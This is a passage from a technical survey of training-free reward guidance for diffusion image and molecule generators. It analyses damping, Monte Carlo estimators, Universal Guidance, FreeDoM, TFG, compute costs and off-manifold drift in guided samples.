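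Real images do not have one known variance, so the user chooses s. Setting s to zero gives a constant λ. On mixtures of Gaussians, where the formula is no longer exact, damping restored much of the spread that plain guidance removed. It also partly corrected the samples when the reward had two peaks.

Dandapanthula and Boffi then tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the brightness inside a circle minus the brightness outside it. Plain guidance increased this reward by removing the welder that the prompt asked for. With a reward for blueness, plain guidance washed out a fox's orange fur. With ImageReward, it produced a single dramatic scene when the prompt asked for a split view of a miner above and below ground. The damped versions kept the welder, the orange fur and the split view.

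These pictures are weaker evidence for the schedule than they seem, because there are only four per setting and no held-out reward. The sampler also applies guidance at only five of the 28 steps and rescales each gradient to length one, so λ no longer has the meaning it has in the theory.

The settings also leave it unclear whether the schedule itself helps. Most damped runs use λ = 100 and √s = 0.1, so λ_t starts at 33 at the noisy end and stays below 37 until noise makes up less than a fifth of the blend. For most of sampling, this is nearly the same as a constant λ of about 33. Only one of the six main tests, an artist working by candlelight, included a constant λ that close to the damped value, at 30. In another, a street market, the damped run starts at λ_t = 67, stronger than the undamped run's constant 50, so the improvement there cannot come from weaker guidance. Testing the schedule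 itself would require comparing it with the best constant λ for each prompt.

### Why more samples help slowly

The plug-in estimate becomes exact as the number of samples, k, goes to infinity. Its gradient is a weighted average of the k one-sample gradients, with weights proportional to exp(λ r). Samples nearer the reward's peak get more weight, which weakens the guidance toward the peak.

In the Gaussian case, the weights can correct the push only by moving the average of the random z away from zero, and that average cannot exceed the largest z in the batch. The expected maximum of k standard Gaussian draws is at most √(2 log k), which is 2.0 for 8 samples, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that outputs of the k-sample and one-sample samplers can be paired so that the two outputs in each pair differ by at most a constant times √(log k).

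They conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many samples. Whether it does depends on how far the reward's peak is from the data. Exact guidance requires the average z to have size

2λ√v_t |x̂_0 − a| / (1 + 2λv_t).

At the noisy end of the running example, the required shift is 2/3, which a few samples could produce. If the peak were at 10 instead of 1, the required shift would be 6.7, and the batch would need more than four billion samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi's test lies between these cases, with variance 0.5, a peak 2.5 units away and λ = 3. The required shift at the start is 2.65, which needs at least 34 samples, and they found that raising k did not help.

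### Choosing between distant modes

Plug-in guidance is too strong within a single mode but can be far too weak between separate modes. For a mixture of Gaussians, exact guidance is a weighted combination of pushes toward the different modes. Each mode's weight includes its average exponentiated reward, so a distant mode can pull very strongly if its reward is high. A single clean image sampled given x_t usually comes from the mode that x_t is already heading toward. The reward gradient at that image shows how to increase reward within that mode but gives no information about a better mode elsewhere.

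Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme case in which the data have two equally likely modes, one positive and one negative, and the reward is 0 for positive values and −R for negative ones. Exact guidance produces a positive value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)). Plug-in guidance does so half the time, however large R or k is, because the reward is constant on each side of zero, so its gradient there is zero.

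This proof depends on the flat reward. With a smooth reward centered in the positive mode, plug-in guidance moved samples toward that mode. Guidance through the clean-image estimate can also influence which mode a sample ends up in while that is still undecided, but it doesn't give the modes the right probabilities.

In a test on a two-dimensional checkerboard, the weakness leaves samples too spread out when the reward has a gradient. The model draws points evenly from 18 separate squares, and the reward is a smooth bump around one location. The exact target has a total variance of 0.46, but the samples have a variance of 1.93 with one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight-sample guidance, because many points stay in squares far from the bump.

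Differentiating the reward is not the only way to obtain a gradient. Zhu and colleagues use the identity

∇h_t(x_t) = E[exp(λ r(x_0)) ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) | x_t],

where the gradient is taken with respect to x_t and falls only on the sampler's next step, a known Gaussian. They run many completions from x_t and weight each one's first step by its final exponentiated reward. With the two-sided reward above, completions that end on the positive side count e^(λR) times as much, so guidance no longer vanishes. The price is many full completions at each guided step. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot control, not on images.

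Best-of-n sampling is simpler. It runs the guided sampler n times from different noise and keeps the output with the highest reward. In the two-mode example, it finds the better mode with probability 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.6 percent for n = 8. This compensates for the failure to select modes, but it does not sample from the reward-tilted distribution. If λR = 1, that distribution gives the better mode a probability of 73 percent, so eight runs select it too often. If the better mode makes up only a thousandth of the model's output, about 700 runs are needed for an even chance of finding it.

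Dandapanthula and Boffi tried best-of-n on FLUX.1 with a prompt for a diner whose neon sign should read "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, and was its log-odds of answering "yes" when asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes":

| Guidance | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
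|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One sample | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight samples | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One sample, damped | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

One-sample guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Damping fixed this, but the improvement over no guidance is within the margin of error because each row is based on only 20 images. When the best of 16 images is kept, all four methods score about the same. Computing time also favors sampling repeatedly without guidance. An unguided image takes 7 to 15 seconds and a guided one 11 to 23, so generating two unguided images and keeping the better one takes only a little longer than generating one damped image, and scores slightly higher. For a reward like this, where a sign is either legible or not, the starting noise matters more than the gradient.

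### Better samples of the clean image

When one predicted image poorly represents all the possible ones, an obvious remedy is to score several. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (Song et al., 2023) introduces LGD-MC, which does this without extra denoiser runs. It draws samples from the Gaussian that ΠGDM assumes, N(x̂_0, r_t² I), averages exp(λ r) over them and differentiates the logarithm of the average. The spread r_t is a setting and, as with ΠGDM, r_t = σ_t is exact in the running example, given enough samples. Song et al. report good results on images and on human motion, where the method guided a pretrained model to generate motion that followed set paths and avoided obstacles.

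Shen and colleagues argue that sampling from a Gaussian around x̂_0 cannot work for images. In high dimensions, Gaussian samples gather in a thin shell around their center. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, each sample's distance from x̂_0 is very close to 128 r_t, and the sample differs from x̂_0 by independent noise in every number. The clean images that could have produced x_t differ in coherent ways, such as the direction a face is turned. The samples are therefore grainy copies of one blurry image, and drawing more of them does not produce a realistic one.

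The objection is strongest for neural reward models, which respond to the whole image. If the reward depends on only a few combinations of pixels, the Gaussian needs the right spread only in those combinations, and the shape of the shell hardly matters. Motion control may be easier partly for this reason, since a path constraint depends on a few coordinates. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes one extra denoising step before drawing samples, which should leave less uncertainty for the samples to represent.

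GLASS Flows, a method by Holderrieth and colleagues that Dandapanthula and Boffi describe, draws from the true distribution behind x_t using the pretrained denoiser. It starts an inner sampler from fresh noise. The inner state x̄_s acts as a second noisy view of the same clean image, and two independent noisy views are equivalent to one cleaner view. In flow-matching notation, the signal-to-noise ratio of the combined view is

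η = √( ((1 − t)/t)² + ((1 − s)/s)² ),

and the combined view itself is

x* = [ ((1 − t)/t²) x_t + ((1 − s)/s²) x̄_s ] / (η(1 + η)).

The denoiser receives x* at noise level 1/(1 + η). If x_t and x̄_s are both half noise, η is √2 and x* is 41 percent noise. The inner sampler uses the denoiser's clean-image estimate to take its next step and continues until s = 0. Different fresh noise gives different clean images, all consistent with x_t. Once this noise is fixed, the inner sampler is deterministic, so the reward's gradient can pass back through it to x_t.

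Each draw requires a whole inner run, which took 50 steps in the checkerboard test. Meta Flow Maps (Potaptchik and colleagues, 2026) and Diamond Maps (Holderrieth and colleagues, 2026) avoid this with networks that can produce a random clean sample from x_t in one step. Each generator needs its own trained network, but that network then works with any reward. The FLUX.1 tests used a Diamond Map with five inner steps. Even with so few steps, using eight samples raised the time per image from 11–23 seconds to 37–76 seconds.

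Realistic samples solve the double-exposure problem because the reward model never scores a blend of two images, but a small batch of them still gives a biased estimate. The logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average, which is another Jensen gap. Better samples would not remove this bias, since the formulas for Gaussian data already assume exact samples of the clean image given x_t.

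### Guiding toward finished drafts

LiDAR, the method of Kim, Shin and colleagues, avoids drawing new samples at every step. By Bayes' rule, the average over clean images behind x_t can be rewritten as an average over the model's ordinary output:

h_t(x_t) = E[p(x_t | x_0) exp(λ r(x_0))] / E[p(x_t | x_0)].

The sampler first makes a few quick drafts x_0^i from the prompt, for example with a three-step solver, and scores them once. Each draft then gets two weights at every later step. Its ordinary weight w_i is proportional to p(x_t | x_0^i), and its reward weight w_i^r is proportional to p(x_t | x_0^i) exp(λ r(x_0^i)). Both sets of weights sum to one. Differentiating log h_t gives

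(√ᾱ_t/σ_t²) Σ_i (w_i^r − w_i) x_0^i.

This moves the sample toward drafts with high rewards and away from the others. It needs no backpropagation and works with rewards that have no gradient. It can also move the sample toward a good draft that is far away, which plug-in guidance cannot do reliably.

Kim, Shin and colleagues prove that the total-variation distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of draft steps. Their bound assumes an average over infinitely many drafts, while their smallest experiments use three. In high dimensions, so few drafts are unlikely to give an accurate average. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, x_t is still 99 percent noise by variance. Even then, with 16,384 independent latent numbers of unit variance, log p(x_t | x_0^i) typically differs by about 18 between two unrelated drafts. That is a factor of tens of millions in probability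 density, so one draft gets nearly all the ordinary weight. With three drafts, LiDAR probably works more like an early decision about which draft to follow than an estimate of h_t.

On SDXL, LiDAR matched the most recent gradient-guidance method on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, and ran 9.5 times faster. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that results improved steeply with more drafts and more accurate ones.

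### What no sampler can do efficiently

Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that for some models, ordinary sampling is fast but no algorithm can sample from the posterior in polynomial time. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography relies on them. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite the NP-hardness results for quadratic rewards from two 2026 papers by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* and *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*.

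A small construction shows how a quadratic reward can be so difficult. Let the model produce n independent pixels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its perfect denoiser is a one-line formula, tanh(√ᾱ_t x_t/σ_t²) for each pixel. Draw a network of links between pixels, and let the reward count the links whose ends have opposite signs:

r(x) = Σ (1 − x_i x_j)/2, summed over linked pairs i, j.

There are 2ⁿ possible images, and every suboptimal image scores at least one point below the best. Once λ exceeds n log 2, the best images have more total probability than all the others combined. An exact sampler at a somewhat larger λ would therefore almost always return an optimal solution to the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

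The denoiser and the reward are both easy to compute here, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining them. The difficulty also depends on a large λ and a network chosen to make the problem hard. Results of this kind show that no sampler can be fast and accurate for every model and reward, but they don't show how well an approximation can do on ordinary images with moderate guidance.

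## Repeated steps and unified training-free algorithms

One gradient step per noise level is often too weak for a demanding reward, and scaling up the gradient can spoil the image before it satisfies the reward. Several training-free methods published since 2023 therefore take extra gradient steps on the clean-image estimate at each noise level, repeat the whole denoising step, or do both. A later algorithm combined these techniques under one set of adjustable settings, which makes it easier to see which of them matter.

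### Universal Guidance

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, set out to guide a diffusion model with any differentiable network trained on clean images. What they call forward guidance is the basic guided step, written as a change to the predicted noise:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s(t) g_t.

Here g_t is the gradient of r(x̂_0) with respect to x_t, and the reward r is the negative of the user's loss. The experiments set s(t) = wσ_t, which adds w g_t to the score, so w corresponds to λ.

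Backward guidance optimizes a change Δ to the clean-image estimate x̂_0 to maximize the reward r(x̂_0 + Δ). It starts at Δ = 0 and takes m gradient steps. These gradients pass through the reward model but not the denoiser, so each takes less compute than a forward-guidance gradient.

The sampler works with predicted noise, so the algorithm has to convert Δ. The original prediction satisfies

x_t = √ᾱ_t x̂_0 + σ_t ε_θ.

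The noisy state is fixed, so a different clean image implies different noise, ε̃:

x_t = √ᾱ_t (x̂_0 + Δ) + σ_t ε̃.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ε̃ = ε_θ − (√ᾱ_t/σ_t) Δ.

When both kinds of guidance are on, the algorithm subtracts the same term from ε̂.

The conversion reduces how far backward guidance moves the next state. In a deterministic DDIM step, the new clean image moves that state by √ᾱ_{t−1} Δ, but the new noise moves it back by σ_{t−1}√ᾱ_t/σ_t times Δ. For a step from ᾱ_t = 0.50 to 0.52, these nearly cancel, so the state moves by only 2.8 percent of Δ. The fraction grows toward the end of sampling and reaches 100 percent at the last step.

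The third part of the algorithm is self-recurrence, also called time travel. After the guided step to x_{t−1}, the sampler adds noise to return to level t:

x_t' = √α_t x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t) ε', with ε' fresh Gaussian noise.

It then repeats the guided step from x_t', for k passes in all, before moving to the next level. Bansal and colleagues added this because guided images often had artifacts. Lowering the guidance strength did not help, since for complex rewards sometimes no strength gave both a realistic image and a good match.

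With Stable Diffusion as the generator, forward guidance and self-recurrence were enough, and Bansal and colleagues set m = 0:

| Task | Guidance network | w | Passes k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | CLIP | 10 | 8 |
| Segmentation map | MobileNetV3 | 400 | 10 |
| Face identity | FaceNet | 20,000 | 2 |
| Object location | Faster R-CNN | 100 | 3 |
| Style of a reference picture | CLIP | 6 | 6 |

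The weights reflect the scale of each loss as well as the strength of guidance. Even allowing for scale, they are hard to interpret as a λ. Bansal and colleagues define the segmentation loss as a sum of cross-entropies over pixels, which is a negative log-probability if the pixel labels are independent. Under Bayes' rule, w would then be 1 rather than the 400 they used.

With forward guidance alone, an unconditional ImageNet model given boxes specifying where objects should appear produced realistic pictures with the wrong objects or positions. Adding backward guidance corrected both. In another test, the algorithm combined three rewards to fill in a missing region of a picture with a dog of a given shape and breed.

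The only evidence for all these tasks is example pictures, without scores. Bansal and colleagues also illustrate self-recurrence only with pictures, using one segmentation map and k = 1, 4 and 10. The parts of the picture fit together better as k increases.

### Why adding noise back helps

Gradients from a clean-image network can push a sample off the data manifold. The denoiser pulls it back, but with one pass per noise level it has little time to do so. Suppose realistic images lie on a flat surface and guidance has pushed the noisy state a distance u away from it. The score pulls the state back with strength u/σ_t². In the random sampler of Ho and colleagues, a step down followed by a return to level t multiplies u by

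1 − (1 − α_t)/σ_t².

For the step from ᾱ_t = 0.50 to 0.52, this factor is 0.92. Ten passes include nine such round trips, which together remove about half the displacement. Each pass also applies the guidance again, which causes some new damage.

The round trip has a more general meaning. Substituting the guided step into the formula for x_t' gives

x_t' = x_t + (1 − α_t)(∇log p_t(x_t) + λ g_t) + noise,

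where the noise has a variance of about 2(1 − α_t). This is a step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that moves uphill in log-density and adds noise in the right proportion to sample from that density. With many small repeats, the walk settles into the density proportional to p_t(x_t) exp(λ r(x̂_0)). At high noise this is the wrong distribution, because it still uses the plug-in estimate. At the clean end x̂_0 equals x_t, and the density becomes the reward-tilted distribution itself.

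In principle, then, recurrence can correct the bias of scoring a single predicted image. The earlier example with N(0, 1) data, reward −(x − 1)² and λ = 1 is simple enough to solve for any k, in the limit of small sampling steps:

| Passes per noise level | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.33 | −0.43 |
| Exact target | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

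Ten passes nearly eliminate the error. The average reward falls because the single-pass sampler was earning more than the target allows.

Reaching the limiting distribution is much harder with images. The random walk takes small steps at low noise levels and rarely crosses between distant modes, so ten passes will not bring it close.

Shen and colleagues offer a different justification, based on how noise hides differences between states. If two states are a distance d apart and each receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total-variation distance between the resulting distributions is 1 − 2Q(d/2σ), where Q is the upper tail probability of a standard Gaussian. In the step used above, the distributions overlap by 80 percent if the states started 0.1 apart, but by only 1.2 percent if they started 1 apart.

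This leads to a bound in which the error shrinks by a constant factor with each repeat. For images, the factor is too close to 1 to be useful. It depends on twice the norm of the whole noisy state, which comes to about 256 for a latent of 16,384 numbers, and at that value the factor differs from 1 only after about 89,000 decimal places. The proof also assumes that the only error repeated passes add comes from the finite step size, although every pass applies the same approximate guidance.

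### FreeDoM and the stages of sampling

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeDoM*, describe the reward through an energy function, which is zero when the image satisfies the condition and larger otherwise. The energy is the distance between features of the condition and features of the clean-image estimate:

E(c, x_t) ≈ Dist(P_1(c), P_2(x̂_0)).

P_1 and P_2 are existing networks. For a face identity, both are the face-recognition network ArcFace. For style, the distance compares correlations between features in the third layer of CLIP's image encoder. FreeDoM handles several conditions with a weighted sum of energies, which works poorly if the conditions conflict. It then takes the basic guided step with −E as the reward.

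This guidance worked in 100 DDIM steps with a model trained only on faces. With an ImageNet model, the results often had little to do with the condition. For example, the prompt "orange" could produce an unrelated image. Yu and colleagues think the score of a model trained on varied images can lead in more directions, so it is more likely to lead away from the condition. Time travel fixed many of these failures, but repeating every step was slow.

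They found that most of the repeats had little effect, and divided sampling into three stages:

- In the chaotic stage, the clean-image estimate is too blurred for guidance to form anything recognizable.
- In the semantic stage, the main content of the picture appears.
- In the refinement stage, the picture hardly changes.

FreeDoM applies the gradient throughout sampling but repeats steps only in the semantic stage, whose start and end the user sets for each model. When Shen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, they used ten passes per step between noise levels 800 and 300 out of 1,000. Repeating steps in this range is consistent with the covariance formula for the denoiser Jacobian, which implies that a reward gradient influences a feature most while the feature's value is not yet determined.

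Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that guidance must act from the early steps, where noise is highest, to be effective. Guidance is difficult there partly because a noise-predicting network's clean-image estimate requires division by √ᾱ_t, so at ᾱ_t = 0.01 any error in the predicted noise becomes ten times larger in the estimate. Lee and Lee recommend models that output the clean image directly, which kept guided samples realistic most reliably in their tests on bird species and style transfer. FreeDoM's early stage may therefore be less chaotic for some models than for others.

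Yu and colleagues compared FreeDoM with TediGAN, a face generator that requires training for such conditions. FreeDoM's images matched the given segmentation maps, sketches and captions more closely. Its FID was about the same for segmentation maps and better for sketches and captions. They measured closeness with the energy that FreeDoM minimizes, which favors FreeDoM in the comparison.

They also report 84 seconds for a 512×512 style-guided image, nearly 30 times faster than the roughly 40 minutes Universal Guidance takes on the same type of GPU. Selective time travel can explain at most a sixfold speedup, because Universal Guidance uses six passes per step for style and skipping every repeat would leave one. The rest must come from other settings, such as the number of sampling steps.

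### One algorithm with five settings

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *TFG*, combined these methods in a single algorithm. Write f(x) = exp(λ r(x)) for the factor by which the target reweights the model. At noise level t, each pass of TFG (training-free guidance) does the following:

1. Compute the clean-image estimate x̂_0.
2. Replace f with a smoothed version, f̃(x) = E[f(x + γ̄σ_t δ)], where δ is standard Gaussian noise.
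3. Compute Δ_t = ρ_t ∇log f̃(x̂_0), with the gradient taken with respect to x_t.
4. Starting from Δ_0 = 0, add μ_t ∇log f̃(x̂_0 + Δ_0) to Δ_0, with the gradient taken with respect to the clean image. Do this N_iter times.
5. Take the ordinary step and add Δ_t/√α_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} Δ_0.
6. Add noise to return to level t, unless this was the last of N_recur passes.

Ye and colleagues call line 3 variance guidance, because the denoiser Jacobian multiplies the gradient by a covariance, and line 4 mean guidance. Earlier methods correspond to particular settings:

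| Method | N_recur | N_iter | γ̄ | ρ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 1 | 0 | 0 | free | 0 |
| LGD-MC | 1 | 0 | free | free | 0 |
| FreeDoM | free | 0 | 0 | free | 0 |
| MPGD, without its autoencoder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | free |
| Universal Guidance | free | free | 0 | free | free |

Two of these matches are looser than the theorem suggests. TFG uses the same N_recur at every noise level, so it cannot restrict time travel to the semantic stage as FreeDoM does. Universal Guidance takes full gradient steps to find Δ and then applies a small fraction of the result. With one gradient step, TFG can reproduce this by using a smaller μ_t, but with several steps, the two methods evaluate the later gradients at different images.

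The smoothing in line 2 comes from LGD-MC, which used it to approximate an average over possible clean images. Ye and colleagues doubt that the averaging is why it works. With variance guidance on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 65.8 percent with one noise sample and 64.9 percent with four. They conclude that the noise itself helps by moving the clean-image estimate around between gradient steps, and they call the technique Implicit Dynamic. Averaging over more samples did not improve accuracy in this test, but there is no result without noise, so the test does not show how much the noise contributes. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) omits the smoothing on the grounds that self-recurrence already averages the guidance over random noise.

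### Searching for the settings

The strengths ρ_t and μ_t can differ at every step, which makes a full search impractical. Ye and colleagues split each into an overall strength and a fixed schedule. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared a constant schedule with schedules proportional to α_t and to 1 − α_t. The schedule proportional to α_t, which increases as the image gets cleaner, was best regardless of the other settings. This agrees with the damping rule derived for Gaussian data, which also weakens guidance at high noise.

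A search sets the remaining parameters, which are the overall strengths ρ̄ and μ̄ and the smoothing γ̄. It starts with values so small that guidance has almost no effect. It doubles each value separately, generates a small batch with every new combination, keeps the best few and doubles again. In the benchmark it ran for at most six rounds, using an eighth of the final number of samples. Six doublings can raise one parameter 64-fold or all three fourfold, so the result can depend on the starting values.

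The benchmark covers 16 tasks with 40 targets and took more than 2,000 GPU-hours. The tasks include deblurring and enlarging pictures, generating a given class or style, combining attributes of a face, controlling six properties of molecules, and repairing audio. TFG beat the best earlier method in 15 of the 16 tasks. Its average gain across all 16 was 8.5 percent relative to that method's score. (The paper's text also gives 7.4 percent, but the 16 results average 8.5.) The median gain was about 6 percent, and the gain for one combination of facial attributes was 0.1 percent.

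These figures measure only how well samples meet the target. In style transfer, TFG reduced the style distance from 4.08 to 3.16, but the images matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 29.0 against 31.5.

### How much is tuning?

The benchmark contains an accidental test of this. All methods ran with a single pass per noise level, and without repeats DPS and FreeDoM have exactly the same settings in TFG's scheme. Any difference between them must come from the values of those settings or other details of the set-up:

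| Task and measure | DPS | FreeDoM | Best earlier method | TFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 class, accuracy (higher is better) | 50.1% | 34.8% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet class, accuracy (higher is better) | 38.8% | 19.7% | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| Deblurring, visible error (lower is better) | 0.390 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Audio inpainting, distance (lower is better) | 643 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 36.3 |

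In every row, the gap between DPS and FreeDoM is larger than TFG's gain over the best earlier method. Ye and colleagues used published settings for the earlier methods where they existed and searched for the rest, but they tuned TFG for each task, so some of TFG's advantage probably comes from the tuning. They write that TFG is guaranteed to do better because it includes the other methods, but that holds only for the best possible settings, which the tuning evidently did not find on the one task where TFG lost.

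Shen and colleagues' comparison on faces suggests the same thing. None of the methods repeated steps, so the main difference between Universal Guidance and FreeDoM, as Shen and colleagues describe them, was the step size. FreeDoM's distance from the given segmentation map was 26 percent lower than Universal Guidance's, and its distance from the given sketch was 34 percent lower.

Self-recurrence matters more than combining the methods. On CIFAR-10, TFG's accuracy rose from 52.0 percent with one pass to 66.8 with two and 77.1 with four, and FID improved from 91.7 to 73.9. Guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images reached 85 percent. On ImageNet, four passes raised accuracy from 40.9 to 59.8 percent. But Ye and colleagues saw FID worsen at around ten passes. With 525 bird species, even four passes produced the requested species only 2.2 percent of the time.

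The guidance network may matter as much as the algorithm. Ye and colleagues ran training-free guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images, setting its noise-level input to "clean" for every image. This produced much less messy images than an ordinary classifier did under identical settings. Tests that use a noise-trained classifier, as some of LGD's did, make training-free guidance look easier than it is.

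### Step-size rules

Because the step size matters so much, a rule that adapts it automatically would be valuable. The DPS rule needs a measurement error, which a general reward lacks. Shen and colleagues adapt a rule from optimization, the Polyak step size. If a loss ℓ has lowest value ℓ*, a small step of size η along the negative gradient g reduces it by about η‖g‖². The step that would close the whole gap, if the loss were linear, is

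η = (ℓ − ℓ*)/‖g‖².

In guidance ℓ* is usually unknown, so Shen and colleagues put the length of the predicted noise in place of the gap. The sampler subtracts

η ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖ g_t / ‖g_t‖²,

where g_t is now the gradient of the loss and η is a constant.

This changes the rule's behavior because the true gap shrinks as the sample approaches the optimum, while the length of the predicted noise stays close to the square root of the number of dimensions. The length of the push is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the length of the gradient. Larger pushes from small gradients help when guidance is stuck on a plateau, but they could overshoot close to the optimum. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't affect the original rule, but it makes this version's push one tenth as large, so η still needs tuning for each loss.

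With 50 DDIM steps, the new step size could turn a face to the left when the unguided sample faced right, which FreeDoM could not do. Shen and colleagues tested the step size alone on generating human motion. For a person walking to a target past obstacles, the squared distance from the target fell from 1.64 with FreeDoM to 0.43, and the penalty for hitting obstacles fell from 7.55 to 0.31. On images, they also averaged each gradient over random distortions of the picture. Together, the two changes raised the CLIP score on ImageNet from 25.9 to 27.7, measured with a different CLIP model than the one used for guidance.

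### Discrete data and candidate sampling

A molecule consists of atom positions, which are continuous, and atom types, which are not. A gradient can move an atom slightly but cannot turn carbon slightly into nitrogen. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TFG-Flow*, therefore guide positions with gradients and types with weighted samples. In their flow model, noise replaces atom types with a mask, and generation gradually reveals them. At time t, where t = 0 is clean, the steps for the atom types are:

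1. Draw K complete sets of atom types from the model's prediction given the current noisy molecule.
2. Score each completed molecule with the property predictor, and weight it by exp(λ r).
3. For every masked atom, compute the weighted share of the K samples that assign it each type b.
4. In a short interval dt, reveal the atom as type b with probability dt/t times that share.

Dividing by the sum of the weights means the predictor never has to score a noisy molecule. Exact guidance would have to consider every combination of atom types, which is about 10¹⁴ for 20 atoms and five types. Lin and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms times the number of types. Rare targets remain hard, as with any estimate of h_t by simulation. The model also predicts only an average for the atom positions, so the error from scoring an average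 remains for them. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 20 percent over the best training-free diffusion method on quantum properties.

Candidate sampling also works for images, as in SVDD-PM, which keeps the best of several possible next states. UniCoDe adds reward gradients, which complement this selection. To first order, each candidate's random noise changes the reward by a Gaussian amount, so picking the best of five improves the reward by only 1.16 standard deviations on average, and further candidates add little. A gradient can shift all the candidates much further. Selection can discard candidates for which the gradient was misleading, and it works with any reward that can be computed.

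### What the repeats cost

The counts below are for one ImageNet image generated in 100 sampling steps. They follow from the algorithms and the numbers of passes used in the experiments above. Each reward gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the reward model.

| Method | Denoiser, forward | Denoiser, backward | Reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 100 | 0 | 0 |
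| DPS | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LGD-MC, 10 noise samples | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| TFG, 1 pass, N_iter = 4 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| TFG, 4 passes, N_iter = 4 | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Universal Guidance, 5 passes, m = 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| FreeDoM, 10 passes in half the steps | 550 | 550 | 550 |

If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, TFG with four passes uses as much denoiser time as generating 12 unguided images, not counting the reward model. On CIFAR-10, that time is better used for unguided sampling. An unguided model produces each of the ten classes about a tenth of the time, so 12 images include the requested class with a probability of 72 percent, close to TFG's 77 percent, and a classifier can select a matching image without distorting it. For one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 12 unguided images would include a match only about 1 percent of the time, compared with a 60 percent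 success rate for TFG.

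## How guided samples leave the data distribution and exploit the reward

A guided sample can fail in two ways. In off-manifold drift, guidance pushes the noisy state into a region with little or no training data, where the denoiser's predictions are unreliable. In reward hacking, the reward rises because of features that do not reflect what it is meant to measure. A badly damaged image often shows both failures, but either can occur alone.

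If a user wants a brighter picture and uses the average pixel value as the reward, the reward measures exactly what the user wants, so there is nothing to exploit. But a guidance step that is too large can still push the noisy state outside the denoiser's training range and leave a bright picture covered in blotches. With the looping videos described earlier, guidance can instead exploit the reward by removing the motion, since a motionless scene loops perfectly and can still look entirely realistic.

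Leaving the data distribution and exploiting the reward each make the other more likely. A reward model is trained on realistic images, and its output on anything else depends on how the network extrapolates. Once a sample has drifted from realistic images, guidance pushes it toward whatever the reward model overrates there. When the reward model is wrong, its gradient often contains fine patterns that no photograph has. Adding these patterns to the noisy state moves the sample away from the data distribution, and the denoiser then has to compute its next clean-image estimate from an unfamiliar input.

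### A line in the plane

Let every clean sample lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at a position drawn from N(0, 1), and let the reward be the sum of the two coordinates. Its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so half of it points off the line. For a noisy state (a, b), the exact clean-image estimate is (√ᾱ_t a, 0), because every clean sample has height zero. The denoiser Jacobian J therefore has √ᾱ_t in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and

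Jᵀ(1, 1) = (√ᾱ_t, 0).

The plug-in estimate pushes the sample to the right and never upward.

Adding the raw gradient (1, 1) to the score also pushes the sample upward at every step. The score pulls it back with strength b/σ_t², which is weak at high noise. With λ = 1 and very small steps, the random sampler of Ho and colleagues produces an average height of 1.25 at ᾱ_t = 1/2. Without guidance, heights at that noise level average zero with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a typical guided state is 1.8 standard deviations above the unguided mean.

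In this example, an exact score still brings the sample back to the line, because its pull grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Real samplers return the sample less reliably. Many add a gradient step of a chosen size after each ordinary step, so no ordinary step follows the last gradient step to correct it. A trained denoiser may also pull the sample in the wrong direction at heights absent from its training data.

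Shen and colleagues ran into a practical version of this problem when generating human motion. They tried to make a person walk to a target using MPGD, which takes the reward's gradient at the clean-image estimate and doesn't pass it through the denoiser. The reward depended only on the final position, so its gradient was zero for every frame except the last. Guidance pushed only that frame toward the target, and the method failed to reach the target accurately. Backpropagation through the denoiser spreads the push over the whole walk because the positions in neighboring frames are correlated.

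### The general result for linear subspaces

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, prove that the line example holds for data on any linear subspace. Write x_0 = Au, where u is a list of d numbers and A is a D × d matrix with orthonormal columns. Noise perpendicular to the subspace carries no information about x_0, so the clean-image estimate depends on x_t only through Aᵀx_t. As an average of points in the subspace, it also lies in the subspace itself. It therefore has the form

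E[x_0 | x_t] = A m(Aᵀx_t)

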